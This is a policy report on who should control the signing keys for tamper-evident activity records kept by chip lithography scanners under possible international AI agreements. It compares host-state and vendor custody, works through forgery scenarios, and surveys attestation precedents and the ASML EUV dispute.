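# Who should hold the signing keys for lithography tool attestation

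## Signed scanner records and the powers over a key

Lithography tool attestation is a possible way of checking how much a chip factory (fab) produces. The scanner, the machine that prints circuit patterns on silicon wafers, would keep records of its own activity and sign them digitally so that outsiders could tell whether anyone had altered them. If states agreed to limit the production of chips for artificial intelligence, these records could supply some of the evidence each state would want that the others were complying. The signatures would be only as trustworthy as the control over the secret keys used to make them. The keyholder could be the state where the scanner runs, the company that built it, an international inspectorate, or several of these jointly.

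### What a scanner does and what it could record

*AI/ML Algorithms and Applications in VLSI Design and Technology* (2022) describes lithography as turning a chip's layout into geometric patterns on masks and then transferring those patterns to the resist, a light-sensitive coating on the wafer. The scanner does the transfer. It projects a reduced image of the mask onto one small field of the wafer, moves the wafer and repeats the exposure until the whole surface is covered. Older and mid-range scanners use deep ultraviolet (DUV) light, and the most advanced use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light. Other machines then etch the wafer or deposit material on it, and it returns to a scanner for the next layer, dozens of times for a modern chip. Each pattern has to line up almost exactly with the one below. Engineers call the alignment error overlay, and according to ChinaTalk's *Lithography*, it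 is the main measure US export rules use to separate permitted scanners from forbidden ones.

A scanner has to track which mask is in place, how many wafers have gone through, when each exposure began and ended, and what dose of light (energy per unit of area) reached the resist. An arms-control record could include these figures and the state of the machine's software. No agreement has set such a list, so this one is inferred from what the machine must measure to function.

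Scanners attract attention because so few companies make them. According to AEI's *The Lithography Loophole*, the Dutch firm ASML ships all EUV tools and 90 percent of immersion DUV tools, which sharpen the image by placing water between lens and wafer. Nikon and Canon of Japan also build DUV scanners. VerWey (2024) notes in *Tracing the Emergence of Extreme Ultraviolet Lithography* that all of today's most advanced AI chips contain semiconductors made with EUV. The output of an EUV scanner therefore affects the supply of these chips fairly directly.

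DUV is the harder case, and probably the one where records would be most useful. Ball (2025), in written testimony to the US House of Representatives, points out that immersion DUV machines can make both older chips, such as 28-nanometre ones, and chips close to the cutting edge. CNAS's *The Export Control Loophole Fueling China's Chip Production* (2025) treats China's access to this older equipment, which can still produce advanced AI chips, as a greater threat than its reported EUV prototype. A register of who owns an immersion scanner therefore reveals little about compliance, and a record of what the scanner did reveals more.

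Even a perfect record needs interpretation, because a count of exposures doesn't show what kind of chips were made. A scanner that exposes 142 wafers an hour, day and night, for 30 days makes 102,240 exposures. If each finished wafer needs 20 exposures on machines of this type, that corresponds to 5,112 finished wafers, which could carry AI chips or telephone chips. Telling them apart would require a record that names the mask and someone to link that mask to a declared design.

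### What proposals for AI agreements provide for fabs

Writers on AI agreements have discussed fabs at length but said little about the data that chip-making machines produce, and most rely on in-person inspections. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) proposes inspections to establish how many chips a fab makes and what kind. Inspectors might take samples midway through production, and the paper mentions continuous monitoring as a further option. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) lists rules that such inspections could check, such as a cap on the number of chips or a ban on unauthorised designs. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes enlisting the fabs themselves, since they have considerable insight into the designs they manufacture, and supplementing this with independent teardowns of finished chips.

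Other provisions concern where the equipment goes. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) places EUV systems in its top tier of controlled items and would track physical parts by barcode, QR code or radio tag. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains the fullest treaty text. It counts lithography tools as AI chip manufacturing equipment and requires consensus in an Executive Council, whose first members would be the United States and China, for every transfer of such equipment between parties. A technical body would coordinate the monitoring of chip production from fabrication onwards, and production would stop wherever monitoring proved infeasible. The Council could also cap the number of AI chips made each year. Scanner records would be useful for monitoring such a cap,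 but the draft leaves the monitoring methods to an annex that is still unwritten.

*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals. Six include some form of chip production tracking, three include fab inspections, and two include export controls on fab equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten add that tracking the equipment as well as the chips would strengthen control over fabs as violations come to require less computing power.

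An appendix to Baker's *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) comes closest to describing scanner attestation. He imagines an agreement under which states declare their advanced AI chips, and the machines that make them, to an international organisation. A state might declare its machines truthfully but under-report what they produce. To detect this, Baker suggests in-line instrumentation on the machines or their power systems, and checks on the fab's purchases of materials and on shipments leaving the site. He estimates that such instrumentation, combined with searches for undeclared machines, inspections for diverted chips and a waiting period before old chips are destroyed, could catch at least 90 percent of attempts to place many chips at secret locations. He offers the scheme to illustrate that verification is possible, not as a policy. Because the instruments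 would sit in a fab belonging to the state under suspicion, someone could change the readings before they reached the inspectors. The standard remedy in computer security is to sign the readings at the source.

The literature discusses keys only for AI chips. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, identify protecting the private key as the main security issue for chips that report their own location, because anyone who extracted the key could fake the location. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, consider the case where the hardware's designer is untrusted and name three needs: generating keys securely, preventing the designer from abusing its customary authority to sign software updates, and being able to revoke keys. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists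 "key management architecture" among the open questions for schemes in which several governments must approve a training run.

This leaves open who should hold a scanner's keys. Ansari's taxonomy of 20 mechanisms has no entry for records signed by chip-making machines, and neither does the comparison by Koopmanschap and Barten. A published scheme may still exist, though these two surveys from 2026 would have been natural places to find it. For now, an answer has to be inferred from nuclear test-ban monitoring, nuclear safeguards and general computer security practice.

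### How a signed record works

The following record covers one hour of a scanner's work. The values are invented.

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| Scanner | SN-0417 |
| Record number | 88,213 |
| Period | 1 April, 08:00 to 09:00 |
| Wafers exposed | 142 |
| Average dose | 31.5 millijoules per square centimetre |
| Mask | M-2207 |
| Hash of running software | 7f3a… |
| Hash of previous record | c29e… |

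A hash is a short string of fixed length that a public formula computes from a text of any length. SHA-256, a widely used formula, always gives 256 bits. If someone changes 142 to 42 in the record above, the new hash looks unrelated to the old one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two different records with the same hash. Each record contains the hash of the one before it, so the records form a chain. If a record is altered or removed, the hash stored in the next record no longer matches the record before it.

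A hash alone does not stop a forger, who can alter a record and simply compute the new hash. This is where keys come in. A signing unit inside the scanner, ideally a small component that resists tampering, holds a pair of matching numbers. One of them, the private key, stays secret; this is the scanner's device key. The other, the public key, goes to everybody. Anyone can work with the public key, but deriving the private key from it would take an unrealistic amount of computation. Writing *m* for the record, *H(m)* for its hash, *d* for the device key and *P* for the public key, the two operations are:

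*s* = Sign(*d*, *H(m)*)

Check(*P*, *H(m)*, *s*) = valid or invalid

The string *s* is the signature. It is valid only for this record, so nobody can reuse it for another. Even someone who has seen thousands of signed records cannot produce a valid signature on a new one without *d*.

The public key *P* is a long number that does not identify its owner, and a forger can generate a key pair in a fraction of a second and claim that it comes from scanner SN-0417. To show whose key it is, a recognised authority issues a certificate, a short statement that "public key *P* belongs to scanner SN-0417", and signs it with its own private key, the certification key. The states that check the records need to obtain only the authority's public key in a trustworthy way, and can then verify the certificates of any number of scanners.

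Attestation combines these pieces into a signed statement by the machine about its identity, software and activity. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), which is about AI agents rather than scanners, describes an attestation report as tying a measurement of the running software to the identity of the hardware, under a key that nobody can extract from the device. It also cites a standard vocabulary that separates the attester, which produces the evidence, from the verifier, who examines it, and the relying party, who acts on the result. For a scanner, the attester is the signing unit, the verifier might be an inspectorate's laboratory, and the relying parties are the governments that have to decide whether a rival is cheating. To examine the record above, the verifier checks the certificate against the authority's public key and the signature against *P*, confirms that the record number and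 the previous hash continue the chain, and compares the software hash with a list of approved versions.

If all four checks succeed, the record came from the holder of the device key and nobody has changed it since. The count of 142 wafers may still be false, because a host state could fit a bypass to the wafer counter and feed the signing unit a false figure, which the unit would sign like any other. Establishing that the sensors are accurate requires other means, such as seals, cameras and inspections.

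### Why one shared secret will not do

A simpler and older way to protect a message is for the scanner and the verifier to share a secret key *k*. The scanner computes a short tag from *k* and the record, and the verifier repeats the computation and compares the results. This works very well between two parties that trust each other, because if a valid tag arrives and the verifier did not make it, the scanner must have.

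A shared key *k* doesn't work between adversaries, because the verifier needs *k* to check a tag and anyone who has *k* can make one. Suppose that an inspectorate publishes a record with a valid tag showing 142 wafers in an hour for which the host state declared 80. The host answers that the inspectorate forged the record. The host may be lying, but the inspectorate could have forged it, and a third government can't tell from the tag whether it did. The problem grows with the number of verifiers. If ten states want to check the records themselves, all ten need *k*, and any of them can then forge a record.

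Public-key signatures let everyone check a record without being able to make a valid one. Giving each verifier a separate secret would not achieve this. The scanner could attach ten tags to each record, one for each state, and each state could check its own. But a state could not use its tag to convince the other nine, because it could have made the tag itself, and evidence in a compliance dispute has to convince others.

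### Five powers over a key

"Holding the key" in practice involves at least five separate powers, and an agreement could give each of them to a different party.

*Generating the device key.* If the signing unit creates its own key from physical randomness and never releases it, no one ever knows the key. If a factory creates the key on a computer and loads it into the unit, whoever runs that computer can keep a copy and sign any record in the scanner's name. The copies are identical, so examining a signature cannot reveal which one made it. A designer can also get the key more subtly, by deliberately giving the unit a weak source of randomness that picks from a small set of keys. The designer can then try every key in the set until one matches the public key. This is already a practical issue for current AI chips. According to Ansari, NVIDIA's H100 anchors its security in keys fused onto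 the chip at manufacture.

The party with the certification key decides which public keys count as genuine scanners. It can certify a key that belongs to no scanner. It can also withhold a certificate from a real scanner, so that the scanner's records are not accepted and an honest state looks as though it had refused to report.

*Authorising firmware.* Firmware is the low-level software that runs in the signing unit. Under the usual arrangement, known as secure boot, the unit checks the firmware's signature and runs only what the holder of the firmware key has approved. That holder can therefore change what the unit does with its sensor readings. Baker and colleagues worry that designers of AI chips could abuse this power to sign updates. The holder can also do harm by refusing to approve a repair for a known weakness, perhaps because it is exploiting that weakness.

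Keys leak and signing units break, so somebody has to be able to revoke a key or certificate by publicly declaring that it is no longer valid. According to Baker and colleagues, revocation keeps a stolen key from becoming a permanent vulnerability. But a hostile holder can abuse this power by revoking a complying state's keys during a crisis, which leaves the state without valid evidence, and a complicit holder can keep quiet about a key it knows to be stolen. If the holder is allowed to declare in June that a key had been unsafe since March, it can also disown three months of embarrassing records.

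*Reading the signed data.* This power does not allow forgery, but fabs may fear it most. Hourly counts, doses and mask identifiers would let a competitor estimate a fab's capacity, its busy periods and the share of its output that goes to a given product. If the records are sent encrypted and only one party can decrypt them, that party also controls what everyone else learns, and may disclose only the hours that support an accusation. The signature itself can also carry concealed information beyond the visible fields, through what is called a hidden channel.

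### Two ways to forge April

Suppose an agreement allows scanner SN-0417 no more than 60,000 exposures in April. The host state runs it at full speed, 142 wafers an hour, and reaches 102,240. The signing unit works properly, and its device key has never left it. Over the month, the unit produces 720 accurate hourly records.

In the first case, a party that holds the certification key helps the host. This party generates a new key pair on an ordinary computer and signs a certificate stating that the new public key belongs to SN-0417. It then writes 720 records with small, plausible variations around an average of 80 wafers an hour, for a total of 57,600 wafers. The first record contains the hash of the last genuine record from March, which every verifier already has, so the chain continues without a break. The host sends the false records and withholds the true ones. Every check succeeds because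 the certificate is valid under the authority's public key, the signatures are valid under the certified key, and the records are numbered in order.

A second certificate for the same scanner ought to arouse some suspicion, but signing units fail and service engineers replace them, so the forgers would say the unit had been replaced. Ending the forgery would be harder, because the real unit has been chaining its own true records throughout April and its first record in May will not link to the last false one. The forgers would have to keep using the second key indefinitely or claim another replacement. An inspector who asked the unit in the machine to sign a fresh random number would expose the scheme at once, because the real unit cannot produce a signature that matches the false certificate. The risk of this kind of forgery is one reason to require several parties to approve each certificate.

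A certifier could also use the same power to frame the host by inventing records that show too many exposures. Verifiers would then have two streams of records for one scanner, each with a valid certificate, and no mathematical way to tell which was genuine.

In the second case, the host's accomplice holds the firmware key instead, and the only certificate is genuine. On 31 March the accomplice approves an update that multiplies every wafer count by 0.56 before the unit writes the record. The unit verifies the approval, installs the update, and signs 720 false records with its own device key during April. The reported total is about 57,250. On 1 May the accomplice approves a second update that restores the honest version. The chain has no break this time because the genuine unit built it, and the unit would return a valid signature on an inspector's random number.

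The software hash in each record might reveal the forgery, provided that something other than the firmware computes it. If the firmware reports on itself, the altered version can report the old hash. Baker and colleagues warn of this problem in AI chips, where malicious firmware may conceal its own properties, and suggest that inspectors may have to take some chips apart and scan the memory that stores the firmware. If a fixed circuit computes the hash, the change becomes visible, and recognizing the forgery then depends on who draws up the list of approved versions. If the holder of the firmware key draws up the list, the altered version will be on it.

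Neither forgery required stealing the device key or breaking the cryptography. Outside evidence would still count against both, because a fab that makes 102,240 exposures has to buy resist and use electricity for all of them, and Baker's scheme includes monitoring purchases to catch this kind of under-reporting. But an agreement that guarded the device key carefully and left certification or firmware to a single interested party would still let that party forge records.

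### The parties and what they want

The host state, whose compliance is in question, wants records that clear it of false accusations if it complies and records it can manipulate if it does not. Either way, it wants to keep its fabs running and their secrets inside the country. Fab operators such as TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC also have customers' designs to protect. Baker reviewed the negotiation of nuclear verification and found much the same pressures to protect state and commercial secrets, limit disruption and cost, preserve industrial competitiveness and respect sovereignty. Nearly all states nevertheless agreed to disclose the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, which suggests that these objections are negotiable.

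The vendor, meaning ASML, Nikon or Canon, wants to sell and service machines, keep its designs from imitators, and stay out of trouble with governments. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce told ASML it suspected that an EUV machine had reached China. ASML denied it, and Gilli, Gilli and colleagues (2026) observe that no supporting evidence has become public. A trustworthy record of where a machine is and what it does would have some value to a company facing such a suspicion. It might also let the vendor make sales that export bans would otherwise prevent. In *You can't address AI's risks by banning ASML's exports*, van Gerven (2026) argues that only international agreements can put meaningful guardrails on AI, and Baker and colleagues suggest that for AI chips, verified use could allow companies more revenue than bans on whole countries. But the vendor also needs its customers' trust.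 A fab that believed its scanners were reporting to a foreign power would look for another supplier, though it might not find one.

The law of the vendor's home state, the Netherlands for ASML and Japan for Nikon and Canon, binds the company directly. That government wants the agreement to hold, but it also has to look after its export industry and satisfy its allies.

The other states in the agreement want early and convincing evidence of cheating. They would not mind learning other things about a rival's industry too, and some may at times prefer accusing a rival to finding out the truth. Many will be hosts themselves. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the United States and China would each check the other, so each would be bound by any rule on keys it imposed.

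An inspectorate would want governments to accept its findings, and their acceptance depends on its reputation for accuracy and discretion. Comparing bilateral with third-party verification, Baker and colleagues remark that a state under inspection may find it easier to trust such a body than to trust a rival. They also caution that a third party may take longer to set up and would lack the intelligence capabilities of a major state. It would also need the host's permission to enter the fab. The host's own engineers can reach the scanner and its signing unit every day, whoever formally receives the five powers, because the equipment stands on the host's territory.

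## Keys held by the host state

The case for host custody begins with that daily access. Under full host custody, the host state would generate the device keys for the scanners on its territory, certify them through its own authority and approve the firmware. Other governments would receive the signed records and the public keys needed to check them.

### The case for host custody

Giving the host state the signing keys would let it forge a machine's records. It can already stop the records whenever it likes, whoever formally holds the keys, because the machine is on its soil and it controls the building, the power supply and the network cable. An outside keyholder would therefore depend on the host's continuing consent, which may make host custody seem more realistic. Outside custody could still protect against forgery if the private key were secure. Baker and colleagues, writing about AI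 chips, call a private key secure if the inspected party cannot read or overwrite it without leaving evidence of tampering. If a scanner's signing unit met that standard, the host could switch the unit off but could not forge its signatures.

The host would also answer for compliance, because an agreement would bind states. If a private fab exceeded its limit, its government would have to explain. It is natural for whoever answers for a figure to sign it, as taxpayers sign their own returns and the tax office checks them. Work on AI agreements often starts from self-reporting too. Ansari describes a scheme in which the developer under inspection logs snapshots of a model during training, and a verifier re-runs selected segments to check the log's consistency. These are good reasons for the host to sign its declaration, but weaker reasons for it to control the key inside the machine, because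 a ministry could sign a monthly total with its own key while the scanner signed hourly records with a key the ministry had never possessed.

The remaining premise is that no host will accept foreign keys in its fabs. This political forecast has some support. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would allow foreign inspectors less physical access to the more sensitive data centres and rely more on automated methods there. Baker and colleagues warn that monitoring devices could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. But fabs already accept considerable foreign control. Gilli and colleagues point out that an EUV machine depends on a steady flow of spare parts, software updates and hands-on servicing from ASML. A state that lets a Dutch company change the software of its most valuable machines has arguably accepted more foreign control than a foreign certificate would involve.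 A government that insists on its own keys at home would also have to accept its rival's own keys abroad, and it may object to that more than to foreign keys at home.

### Signing a false record

The main objection to host custody is that the inspected party could sign any record it likes. In the earlier example, scanner SN-0417 made 102,240 exposures under an April limit of 60,000. An accomplice with a false certificate had to explain the existence of a second certificate, and the real unit would fail an inspector's random-number test.

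A host that has the device key avoids both problems. It writes the same 720 false records, signs them with the scanner's own key, loads the last one into the signing unit so that May's records continue the chain from it, and deletes the true records. An inspector who sends the unit a random number still gets it back correctly signed. The signature therefore gives other governments no more reason to believe the host's figure of 57,600 exposures than a letter from its ministry would.

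### What a host signature still proves

A signed record is much harder for a host to disown than a letter, which it can later call a draft, a clerical error or a forgery. Once other governments have a copy of the record, the host cannot replace 57,600 with another figure. It also cannot safely give different figures to different governments. If two of them compare records and find different ones numbered 88,213, both validly signed, they have proof of double-dealing without knowing anything about the fab.

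A host state that signs a declaration with its own key has to keep to one account, which is usually called commitment. If other evidence later contradicts that account, the host cannot change its declaration to fit, and any third government can confirm for itself what the host declared.

Suppose the host hides its excess by reporting SN-0417 as idle for 300 of April's 720 hours. The other 420 hours, reported accurately at 142 wafers each, come to 59,640 exposures, just under the limit. Suppose also that other governments have independent evidence about five hours, in effect picked at random. The false declaration survives only if all five fall among the 420 accurate hours, and the probability of that is

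420/720 × 419/719 × 418/718 × 417/717 × 416/716 ≈ 0.067

The chance of contradicting at least one false record is therefore about 93 percent.

Checking the host's signed records against outside evidence only works if the host does not know, when it signs, which hours others can check. An announced inspection would fail because the host would report that day accurately. A deadline of an hour or two for each record would make the host choose its account before it learns what others have seen, whereas a year-end deadline would let it fit the account to that evidence.

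Scher and Thiergart include cameras, interviews with employees and inventory audits among the ways to monitor a fab. For AI data centres, Baker and colleagues add whistleblower programmes and national intelligence, but they consider the effectiveness of both unclear. Whistleblowing depends on how many accomplices a violator needs and how loyal they are. Some contradictions would damage the host's account more than others. If the fab bought enough resist for 100,000 exposures and the host signed for fewer, the host can say that the fab stored or wasted the surplus. A dated recording of the scanner running during an hour the host signed as idle would be much harder to explain, if others accepted it as genuine.

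The host may also withhold records. Because the records are numbered, a gap would be visible, but it would not prove overproduction. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear non-proliferation, a refusal to cooperate can count as a sign of a substantive violation, and that an agreement could define the refusal as a procedural violation in itself. The same rule could cover late and missing scanner records.

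### When the host says its key was stolen

A commitment does little to bind a host that can disown it by claiming its key was stolen. Suppose every government received the April records on time, and they list 300 idle hours. In June, a recording emerges that shows the scanner running during one of those hours. The host then announces that someone stole the device key in March and that the April records are not its own.

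Claiming that a thief sent April's records would be a poor excuse for the host. It would mean that the host sent no records of its own for a month and didn't notice that others were receiving them in its name. The host would also have to produce the true records now, and these would show the excess if they matched the recording. Two rules suggested by ordinary security practice would weaken the excuse further. A report of theft could apply only to records that arrive after it, so that those already received would still count as the host's own. The host could also countersign each month's chain with a second key, kept offline in a ministry, so that it would have to claim that both keys were stolen to disown April's records.

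A leak is harder to deal with. The signing unit might make accurate records totalling 102,240 exposures, which the host replaces before sending anything. If an engineer passes the originals to another government in June, their signatures will be valid, but the host can reply that a hostile intelligence service stole the key and forged the records. The originals have no standing under the rule about arrival, because nobody received them in April. The claim of theft is also believable. According to Baker and colleagues, a graduate student with a laptop broke Intel's Trusted Platform Module, which had a high security certification, in 2020. One expert told them that researchers had broken the guarantees of every hardware security module they could obtain.

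A rival might steal the key and frame an honest host in this way. A third government could not tell the forgery from the engineer's leak by the signatures alone, so it would have to check whether the 720 hourly counts and mask numbers fit the fab's electricity use, purchases and shipments. A forger abroad would find it difficult to match all of these, but might manage it if the intelligence service that stole the key had also broken into the fab's computers.

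If the key had been created inside a sealed unit and had never left it, claiming it was stolen would mean claiming that the unit had failed, and inspectors could open the unit and look for damage. But if the host has always had its own copy, inspecting the unit would reveal little. An agreement could at least make claims of theft expensive by requiring the scanner to stay idle until inspectors had watched the creation of a new key. A fab that runs its scanners day and night would lose production, even if its key really had been stolen.

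### Electronic passports as a precedent

States already hold their own signing keys and rely on each other's signatures for electronic passports. Under the rules of the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for air travel, each country that issues these passports runs its own top-level certification authority, with no world authority above it. The national authority certifies the keys that sign the data on the passport's chip, including the holder's name and photograph. Countries exchange the authorities' certificates directly or through ICAO, and each country decides whose certificates its border officers will accept.

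Scanner records could work the same way. Each host would publish the public half of its certification key, and other governments would decide for themselves whether to accept records certified under it. No host would have to allow a foreign key in its fabs.

The comparison with passports fails because a different party is under suspicion. At a border, it is the traveller, who may have altered the photograph or bought the passport from a forger. The issuing state normally has no reason to help with this, so its signature is good evidence that the passport is genuine. With scanner records, the state that signs is the one under suspicion. The closer parallel is a passport that a government issues to its own spy under a false name. Its signature is valid, so checking it does not help the border officer detect the false name.

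Refusing a host's scanner records is also more disruptive than refusing a passport, which only means questioning one traveller for an hour or turning him away. A government that stops accepting the records has to find other evidence about every fab in the host's country or consider leaving the agreement.

### Scanners built in the host state

When a foreign company builds a scanner, someone outside the host state knows that the machine exists, where it went and what software it had when it left the factory. A domestic vendor answers to the same government as the fab. An agreement might assign certification or firmware to the vendor, but the host could take control of either by order, so it would in effect hold the keys. This is also true of Nikon and Canon machines in Japanese fabs. China is the harder case because an agreement on AI chips would probably have the United States and China checking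 each other, and China is trying to replace foreign scanners with its own.

Its progress varies greatly by machine type. Dry scanners, which print coarser patterns than immersion machines, are the furthest along. Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE) presented a new generation of them in November 2026. According to *Китай представил новое поколение собственных литографических машин* (2026), a Russian news report, the company claims that Chinese logic and memory fabs already use its equipment and that such machines have processed more than 10 million wafers.

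Immersion DUV scanners matter more for AI chips, and reports on whether China is producing them conflict. The Straits Times' *China starts production of home-grown immersion deep-ultraviolet chipmaking tools, source says*, a Reuters story from July 2026, cites one unnamed source for its claim that the state-owned company Aishengna leads the production effort. It also cites plans for about five machines in 2026 and roughly 20 in 2027. In September, however, Tom's Hardware's *China's EUV technology 'at a similar stage to ASML in 2004'* said that no Chinese company had yet established mass production of immersion scanners. Stanciuc (2026), in *China's answer to ASML runs on German lenses*, relays a Financial Times report that the chipmaker SMIC and the electronics company Huawei are both testing such a machine. These accounts are compatible if "mass production" means a handful of scanners that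 customers are still testing. Gilli and colleagues take the same view.

EUV is further off. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (December 2025) reported that a laboratory in Shenzhen had built a prototype with the help of former ASML engineers. It generated EUV light but had not produced a working chip. The government's target for working chips was 2028, though people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The experts interviewed in Jo's *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (October 2026) doubted that China could develop a viable EUV machine within the next decade. The start-up Langdao Silex had just shown a prototype light source, but as Tom's Hardware's *China startup demoes prototype EUV light source* notes, a light source is only one part of a scanner, and nobody has verified the company's figures. According to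 *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026), a Huawei executive confirmed the same month that China was developing EUV equipment but gave no date.

Negotiators would therefore need to decide how to handle Chinese immersion scanners well before Chinese EUV. If the reported plans hold, there would be about 25 of the immersion scanners by the end of 2027, few enough for inspectors to visit each one. Machines that China never declared would be harder to deal with, because a certificate covers only a registered scanner, and domestic machines have no foreign sales records to check against the register. As an example of how far secrecy can go, Reuters describes engineers on the Shenzhen project working under false names in a compound where nobody outside was supposed to know what they were building.

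Foreign parts might reveal some machines. The immersion scanner in Stanciuc's account uses lenses from the German company Zeiss, although Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. The EUV prototype reportedly contains export-restricted components from Nikon and Canon. But buyers sometimes use intermediaries to hide their identity, and each part China learns to make at home removes one of these clues.

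For declared machines, a separate monitoring device may be more promising than the scanner's own signing unit. Baker and colleagues suggest this for AI chips whose suppliers the verifier does not trust. Both sides would agree on a simple, open design, the host would scan the devices for hidden additions, and the verifier would rely on sealed enclosures and inspect a random sample. If China allowed such a device on its scanners, the device could count exposures with its own sensors and sign the count with a key that neither the fab nor the scanner's builder had ever held.

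## Keys held by the scanner vendor

The vendor of an imported scanner can give it an identity before it enters the host country. Under full vendor custody, ASML, Nikon or Canon would fit the signing unit at the factory, certify its device key, approve its firmware and revoke any key that leaked. The signed records would probably pass through the vendor's computers on their way to other governments.

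### Why the vendor is a natural choice

At the factory, the vendor knows which machine it has and what software the machine runs. Its engineers can watch the signing unit create a device key and can certify the key the same day. The vendor is also well placed to judge the excuse used in the April forgery, that the scanner had a new signing unit. It employs the engineers who replace these units, so it would know whether any of them had replaced that one.

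The vendor also wrote the software that moves the wafer and counts the exposures, so any other party approving firmware for the signing unit would depend on the vendor to explain where the figures came from. The vendor knows each scanner's top speed too, which can change after delivery. According to Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026), ASML's next EUV model will process up to 260 wafers an hour, compared with 230 for the current one, and the company sells upgrades that speed up scanners already in use. Thirty more wafers an hour adds up to 21,600 more exposures in a 720-hour month. A verifier unaware of such an upgrade would underestimate how much the machine could produce.

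Much of the necessary data already reaches the vendor's staff. ASML's *Our business strategy* describes real-time data from more than 100,000 sensors and moving parts in the company's systems. It profiles a support engineer in Arizona who reads data from customers' EUV machines remotely while colleagues work on site, and who continuously monitors the equipment's health on dashboards. But the fab still controls access. The engineer has to justify each request for extra time on the machine, and he talks about respecting how sensitive customers' information is. ASML collects this data to keep machines running, and data that is adequate for repairs may not convince a hostile government.

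### How processor makers vouch for their own chips

Computing has a working precedent for vendor custody. Intel, AMD and Nvidia sell processors that can prove to a remote customer what software they are running. For example, a hospital that rents computers from a cloud company may want proof that its program runs in a protected area of the processor that the cloud company cannot read. In the current form of Intel's SGX technology, the proof works as follows.

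1. Intel generates a random secret for each processor, burns it into the chip during manufacture and keeps a copy.
2. The processor computes a signing key from this secret and the version number of its firmware. Intel computes the same key from its copy and certifies the public half.
3. When the hospital's program starts, the processor computes a hash of the program's code.
4. A small Intel program on the same processor signs the hash with an attestation key, which the processor's certified key has endorsed.
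5. The hospital follows the signatures back to Intel's root key, compares the hash with that of the program it meant to run, and consults Intel's lists of revoked keys and outdated firmware.

AMD's system is similar. The key depends on a secret in the chip and on the firmware version, and AMD certifies it. Nvidia certifies the keys in its AI chips and runs an online service that compares a chip's firmware with reference values Nvidia publishes.

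Intel therefore generates the underlying secret, certifies the key, approves the firmware and decides on revocation. In an older version of SGX, it also checked every signed statement on its own server. Customers accept this concentration of power largely because Intel has little to gain from deceiving the hospital. Cloud companies buy Intel's chips, much as fabs buy ASML's scanners, but they want the proof to be sound because it helps them win business. A host state that intends to exceed its limit wants the proof to be unsound.

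Researchers have broken these systems repeatedly, with varying results. In 2018 the Foreshadow attack extracted an attestation key from an Intel processor by exploiting how the chip runs instructions ahead of time. Anyone with that key could vouch for a program that had never run under protection. Intel issued a firmware update. Because Intel ties the keys to the firmware version, updated processors could obtain new keys while Intel marked the old version as out of date. A vendor that controls the whole system can organise such a recovery quickly.

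In 2019 Robert Buhren and colleagues in Berlin used a firmware flaw in AMD's first generation of server chips to extract the keys that identified individual chips. Fixing the firmware could not restore trust, because the keys did not depend on the firmware version and a chip's owner could reinstall the flawed version. Two years later, Buhren and other colleagues obtained secrets from three generations of AMD chips by briefly disturbing the supply voltage. An attacker could then use the stolen keys to sign false statements on any computer.

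The TEE.fail attack of October 2025 is the most worrying for scanners. Researchers placed a device costing less than 1,000 dollars between a server's processor and its memory, and recovered attestation keys from fully updated Intel machines. They also used the keys to undermine the attestation of Nvidia's AI chips. Intel and AMD replied that they do not claim their products resist such physical attacks. A host state has the scanner in its own building and can spend far more than 1,000 dollars, so the signing unit would need physical protection beyond what these processor makers promise. Because its job is simpler than a server processor's, the unit could keep its key and all its working memory inside one sealed chip, which would at least leave no exposed memory connection to tap.

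Keys can also leak from the vendor. In 2023 a ransomware gang published files from the computer maker MSI, including the keys that control which start-up firmware more than 100 of its products will accept. MSI could not replace these keys on computers it had already sold, because the chips permanently store a hash of the matching public key. A scanner vendor that kept copies of its device keys would run a similar risk, since a single theft could expose every machine. ASML is an attractive target. *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China* (Gore-Langton, 2026) describes a 2018 US court ruling that a competitor founded by former ASML staff had stolen company secrets. If each signing unit generated its own key, the vendor would avoid part of the risk, but it would still have to guard the certification and firmware keys.

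### The dispute over an EUV machine in China

In April 2026, US Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick raised with ASML's leadership the suspicion that one of its EUV machines had reached China, where export rules had never allowed one. ASML responded by circulating a document titled "No Indication of Any ASML EUV System in China" among officials in Washington. Jacobs reports in *The Trump administration suspects an ASML chipmaking machine made it into China* that the document listed 314 EUV machines in use worldwide and 26 decommissioned, none of them in China. ASML also stated that it could automatically detect "any interruption, abnormal behavior, or loss of connectivity" across these machines, and that customers could not move one without its help.

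This did not satisfy the administration. Senior officials told Bloomberg anonymously that ASML was not acting in good faith. They claimed to have evidence that it had shipped transport equipment and components for EUV systems to Chinese customers, but they released none of it and did not say they had proof that a machine was operating in China. ASML denied shipping any such equipment. Gore-Langton notes that the Commerce Department did not answer when Bloomberg asked whether it had proof, and that ASML was left trying to prove a negative.

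Outsiders mostly doubted the accusation. Liu (2026), in *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality*, reports that some industry observers were sceptical and even ridiculed it, because the machines weigh about 180 tonnes and need extensive installation and calibration. In July, The Economist's *Has China obtained the world’s most important machine?* reported that many experts thought it highly unlikely that a whole machine had reached China. Some thought components might have arrived through ASML's suppliers or other third parties. People who had heard the US case described it as "unverified" yet "not unfounded". The Dutch trade minister said on 2 July that his government was not investigating.

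The matter has not been publicly resolved. Centrum.cz's *USA obvinily nejcennější firmu Evropy, že propašovala zakázaný stroj do Číny* found no formal US penalty against ASML in public material from June. Zhang's (2026) *Netherlands Seeks To Block US Bill Restricting China's Access To Chipmaking Tools* describes how, by November, the argument between Washington and The Hague had turned to a bill that would restrict the sale and servicing of DUV machines.

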